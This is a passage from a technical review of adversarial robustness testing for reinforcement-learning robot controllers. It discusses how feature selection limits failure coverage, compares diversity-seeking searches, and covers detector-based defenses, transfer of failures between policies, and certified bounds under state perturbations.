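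An attacker who ranks features by changing one at a time will never find this failure. The product of x and y stays at zero unless both change, so each feature looks harmless and selection drops both. Keeping only one wouldn't help, because the other would stay at zero. Even the exact single-feature check that Gross and colleagues use would correctly show that neither feature can cause the failure alone.

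A random forest has a better chance because it learns from runs in which both features vary. When x is close to 1, about 10% of random values of y cause a fall, while none do when x is between −0.8 and 0.8. A decision tree can learn this pattern, but only if its data include enough of these failures, and 40 random trials have a 65% chance of producing none. The two features also have to outrank others that cause more common failures.

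Feature selection excludes a larger share of combinations than of individual features. Selecting nine of the Humanoid's 47 features (19%) keeps only 36 of the 1,081 possible pairs (3.3%) and 84 of the 16,215 groups of three (0.5%). The share of actual failures missed could be much smaller than the share of combinations excluded, since a good ranking should keep many of the combinations that cause failures.

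A tester could directly measure how many failures the reduced search misses. At the Humanoid's random failure rate of 0.38%, about 263,000 random runs over all 47 features would produce 1,000 falls. The tester would then repeat only the 1,000 runs that ended in a fall, with the 38 unselected features back at their original values. Any fall that disappears needed at least one of those features, so the reduced search could not have found it. Xiong and colleagues don't report such a test.

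### Counting different kinds of failure

Failures have no natural division into kinds. Xu and colleagues group failed runs by how they unfold over time, which they measure for a simulated humanoid by the height of its torso. A forward fall and a sideways fall would therefore be in the same group if the torso dropped at the same speed. The number of groups also affects how methods compare. On the driving task, some competing methods covered more groups than *DreamTest* when the researchers used a few broad groups, but fewer when they used many narrow ones.

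A stricter measure compares the failures a search finds with a large sample of all failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) separately reports the share of generated runs that end in a collision, how closely those runs match common failures, and how much of the full variety of failures they cover. Getting the reference sample took three weeks on a computer cluster. For one of four traffic scenarios, finding 1,028 collisions took 707 million simulations.

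*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off between attack strength and coverage most clearly. Its method selects tests that seem likely to fail and differ from earlier ones. In an experiment on vision software for self-driving cars, the researchers removed parts of the method. Their coverage measure is based on the average distance between failing scenarios, so a higher value means the failures are more spread out.

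| Tests chosen for | Share that failed | Share that failed severely | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely failure only | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Likely failure and variety | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Variety only | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Choosing tests only for likely failure gave the highest success rate and the lowest coverage. The system under test was not a trained controller. The same method was also used to test a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 30 trials per search. About 60% of its tests caused a failure, compared with 50% for a competing method. Severe failures occurred in 20% of its tests and in none of the competitor's. The robot results come from only two repetitions.

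*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) tested trained policies more extensively, with 50 repetitions for each. It compared INDAGO, which searches only for likely failures, with INDAGO-Nexus, which also rewards distance from earlier tests. On a parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 instead of 14.5) but more distinct kinds of failure (7 instead of 5). For a self-driving car, it raised the number of kinds from 3 to 5.5. For a simulated humanoid, both methods found a median of one kind.

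However, choosing tests for variety doesn't always reduce the number of failures found. INDAGO-Nexus produces a set of candidate tests and then chooses one. On the parking task, always taking the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure led to 7 failures of 4 kinds, while a compromise between likely failure and variety led to 10 failures of 7 kinds. The predictions come from an imperfect model, so following them too closely can waste tests. In one comparison with the car, the result was the opposite, as the highest predictions led to 50 failures of 6 kinds and the compromise to 30 failures of 5 kinds.

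These experiments show that the success rate and the variety of failures can move in opposite directions. None of them restricted the search to a few features, so they don't show how much variety an attack loses when it keeps 20% of the Humanoid's features.

### Training a defense on the failures found

The failures an attack misses matter more if an engineer uses the attack's results to protect the policy. Xiong and colleagues built a defense that leaves the victim policy unchanged and adds a trained detector and a trained backup policy. The backup policy takes control in any state the detector classifies as unsafe.

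The detector learns from the runs collected during the guided attack. Every state in a safe run is labelled safe, and every state after the perturbation in a failed run is labelled unsafe. The backup policy then trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 for each state the detector classifies as safe and 0 for the others, plus a term based on the safety margin.

The researchers measured how many attacks on the original policy the defense stopped. They then ran a new search against the defended policy and counted how many fewer unsafe states it found. The table shows results for five of the 20 systems.

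| System | Attacks stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 91.9% | 22.93% |
| Hopper, PPO | 97.8% | 27.97% |
| Hopper, A2C | 91.4% | 43.51% |
| Ant, DDPG | 94.3% | 93.57% |
| F-16, PPO | 96.4% | 96.69% |

The Humanoid's reduction was the smallest of the 20. If that reduction applies to the original attack success rate of 2%, the new search still made about 1.5% of runs unsafe. A defense that stops nine in ten known attacks can therefore leave most of the policy's vulnerability in place.

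Feature selection may not explain the Humanoid's small reduction, even though the Humanoid was the only system on which Xiong and colleagues say they used it. The Hopper's PPO policy had almost as small a reduction, and the Hopper has only 12 features. The researchers also don't say which features the fresh search could change. If it used the same nine as the original search, the original could have found all the same failures, and the excluded features can't explain them.

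Other plausible causes are states that are impossible to recover from, detector errors on states unlike those in its training data, and falls caused by the backup policy itself. With a more cautious detector, the backup policy took over more often, and the Humanoid and the Hopper became less safe. The backup policy had learned to return the robot to states the original policy could handle, not to walk safely by itself.

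No experiment has varied the share of features attacked when training such a defense, so the cause remains unknown. An engineer could train separate defenses on equal numbers of failures from attacks on 20%, 50% and 100% of the features, then run a new search over all 47 features to see whether training on narrower attacks leaves more weaknesses. Retraining against AGMR, which changes every feature, protected a four-legged robot from other attacks, but that study did not compare AGMR with a narrower attack either.

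Repeated failures may also be less useful as training data than varied ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares training on many copies of one critical example with training on different examples. By the standard formula for correlated samples, N examples with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. 100 failures are therefore equivalent to about two independent examples if ρ is 0.5, and about nine if ρ is 0.1. The study did not measure these correlations for real robot policies. According to the paper, a policy trained on selected failures may also become less reliable in other situations.

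### Do other policies fail from the same states?

Xiong and colleagues tested the unsafe states found for one policy on other policies for the same robot, and the failure rates varied widely. On the Hopper, nearly all of PPO's unsafe states also made A2C fail, but few of A2C's made PPO fail. TRPO's unsafe states made A2C fail in 97% of cases and PPO in only 23%. On the Ant, states found for the DDPG policy made every other policy fail more than 78% of the time. Failures transferred less often between HalfCheetah policies, and states found for the SAC policy rarely made any other policy fail.

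When attacks transfer poorly between policies, an attack on one policy reveals little about another, and a feature ranking may not transfer either. The researchers had only one Humanoid policy, so it isn't known whether the nine features selected for it would suit another.

Transfer can also improve coverage with little computation. An engineer who has already attacked several policies for the same robot can test a new policy from all the unsafe states those attacks found, with one run per state. This might reveal failures that a search against the new policy alone would miss.

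### When a narrow search makes sense

Testers may have good reason to ignore some failures. The L∞ limit lets an attacker change every feature independently, which can produce physically implausible states. For example, lowering the Humanoid's torso without bending its knees could push its feet into the floor. A tester with 40 trials per state may prefer perturbations that a real bump or faulty sensor could cause.

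This argument supports choosing features by plausibility but not by influence. Shi and colleagues chose by plausibility when they attacked only the orientation estimate. A random forest that selects by influence may discard a realistic error because it rarely causes a fall and keep an unrealistic one because it often does.

A tester may also care most about likely or severe failures. Looking for likely failures is a good reason to concentrate on part of the search space, if the tester can estimate how often each perturbation occurs. The case for concentrating is weaker for severe failures, because Parashar and colleagues found more of them when they also searched for variety.

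The choice of features matters most when a search finds no failures and someone treats the result as evidence of safety. If n independent random trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.0075% for 40,000 trials. But this bound applies only to the distribution of perturbations the tester sampled from. In the example with x and y, a search that leaves both at zero will find no failures however many trials it runs, even though 1.1% of random perturbations to the pair cause a failure.

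Guided searches don't provide even this limited guarantee, because each trial depends on earlier ones. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example with a policy that has to drive a car up a hill. In 19 of 20 repetitions, a method that used a generative model to propose tests found no failures in 100,000 tests, while random testing needed an average of about 2,177 to find one. The failures were near the middle of the allowed range, but the generative model tends to concentrate on the edges. Another search found many failures of a cart that balances a pole but missed an entire group of them, and Lin and colleagues think more tests would probably not have helped.

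Tests can also leave out attack objectives and timings, as well as features. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, across 20 simulated tasks. Attacks on the agents' value predictions or internal representations could do as much damage as attacks on their actions, and early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. A policy that withstands one attack objective and timing may therefore still fail under another.

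### Widening the search

The simplest remedy is to reserve some trials for random changes to all the features. Under an L∞ limit, about 278 random trials would have a 95% chance of finding a failure like the one in the example, whether the robot has two features or 47. Reserving ten of the 40 trials per state would reduce the guided trials by a quarter and provide 10,000 random trials over a 1,000-step run. That is enough for a 95% chance of finding any failure that occurs in at least 0.03% of random trials on average.

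The attacker could also change the selected features from one state to the next. If each of 1,000 states gets a new random set of nine features, each pair of features appears together in about 33 states and each group of three in about five. Random selection probably lowers the success rate, since most random sets leave out the strongest features. As a compromise, the attacker could always keep the top five and draw the other four at random. Each pair of lower-ranked features would then appear together in about seven states. The attack could still miss a failure that occurs only at certain moments in the walk.

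Prior random testing, a method from Lin and colleagues, spreads tests more evenly than random sampling does. It builds each test one feature at a time, placing each value in a large gap between earlier tests. It also favors values that are likely to make the task harder, which for a humanoid means the ends of each feature's range. The researchers tried it on a MuJoCo humanoid, changing all 47 numbers in its starting state by up to 0.01. It found the first failure after 525 tests on average and 1,461 in the worst repetition, compared with 1,261 and 3,069 for random testing. The experiment didn't separate the effects of even spread and extreme values, so the improvement may come from the extreme values. The researchers say they checked that a policy could pass even the hardest tests, so the failures were avoidable.

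With enough recorded data, a guided search can also cover all the features. Xu and colleagues trained *DreamTest*'s model on logs of 12,000 episodes from a humanoid policy's training. The model predicts how a run will unfold from a starting state and estimates the chance of a fall. They scored 3,000 starting states, each with up to 0.03 of change in any of the 47 features, and ran the 50 with the highest scores. On average, 21.5 of the 50 produced new failures, compared with at most 4.0 for methods without a learned model. The best competing learned model averaged 17.6, and its difference from *DreamTest* could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues allowed changes 30 times as large as the ε used by Xiong and colleagues, and an outside attacker is unlikely to have the training logs.

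A search can also reward new kinds of failure, as INDAGO-Nexus does. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a two-level search for systems with neural-network controllers. An outer loop picks starting points that increase coverage, and an inner loop searches near them for inputs that reduce the safety margin. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) instead trains a generative model to reproduce the whole range of failures, and reports better coverage than competing methods on every problem tested. None of these methods can find a failure that depends on changing a feature the search holds fixed, so they should be used alongside wider trials.

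### Bounds that cover every feature

A mathematical bound can rule out failures without searching for them. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several methods for bounding the effect of false readings, most of which smooth the policy by adding random noise to everything it reads. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the policy receives nearly the same distribution of readings with or without the attack, so the outcomes can't change much.

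Suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of σ, and the smoothed policy completes a run without falling with probability p. If the attacker's changes over the whole run have a total L2 size of at most r, the probability of completing it under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability. An attacker who changes k readings by up to ε at each of 1,000 steps has r = ε√(1,000k). If p is 99% and σ is 0.1, the bound gives:

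| Readings the attacker can change | ε | r | Guaranteed chance of no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nine | 0.001 | 0.095 | 92% |
| All 44 | 0.001 | 0.210 | 59% |
| All 44 | 0.002 | 0.420 | 3% |

The guarantee in the first row applies whichever nine readings the attacker chooses, so the engineer doesn't need to rank the readings. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the attack grows. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) likewise reports that the guaranteed return of smoothed policies drops rapidly to zero as the allowed perturbation increases. More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but the noise in this example is already 100 times the smaller ε, and a real Humanoid policy might not walk with readings that noisy.

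Li and colleagues extend this kind of bound from average return to a measure that also penalizes variable returns. Training policies to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed value, until the policies became too cautious. The review also describes ReCePS, a method that can limit the number of values an attack changes (the L0 norm) instead of the combined size of the changes. This resembles the limit that feature selection imposes, but it covers every possible selection at once.

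Another approach uses the policy's smoothness. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that an attack on the readings can reduce a policy's expected return by at most αcLε. L limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, c depends on the type of policy, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R, where R is the largest possible reward per step. Removing weights from the network cannot increase this bound.

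The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, α is 19,802, while the return cannot drop by more than 200. If c is 0.4 and ε is 0.001, the bound is uninformative once L exceeds about 25. L is a product over the network's layers, so three layers with a value of 3 each give L = 27.

These bounds apply only to false readings, not to an attack that shifts the Humanoid's body. For that attack, an engineer still has to rely on trials and can claim safety only for the features those trials changed.
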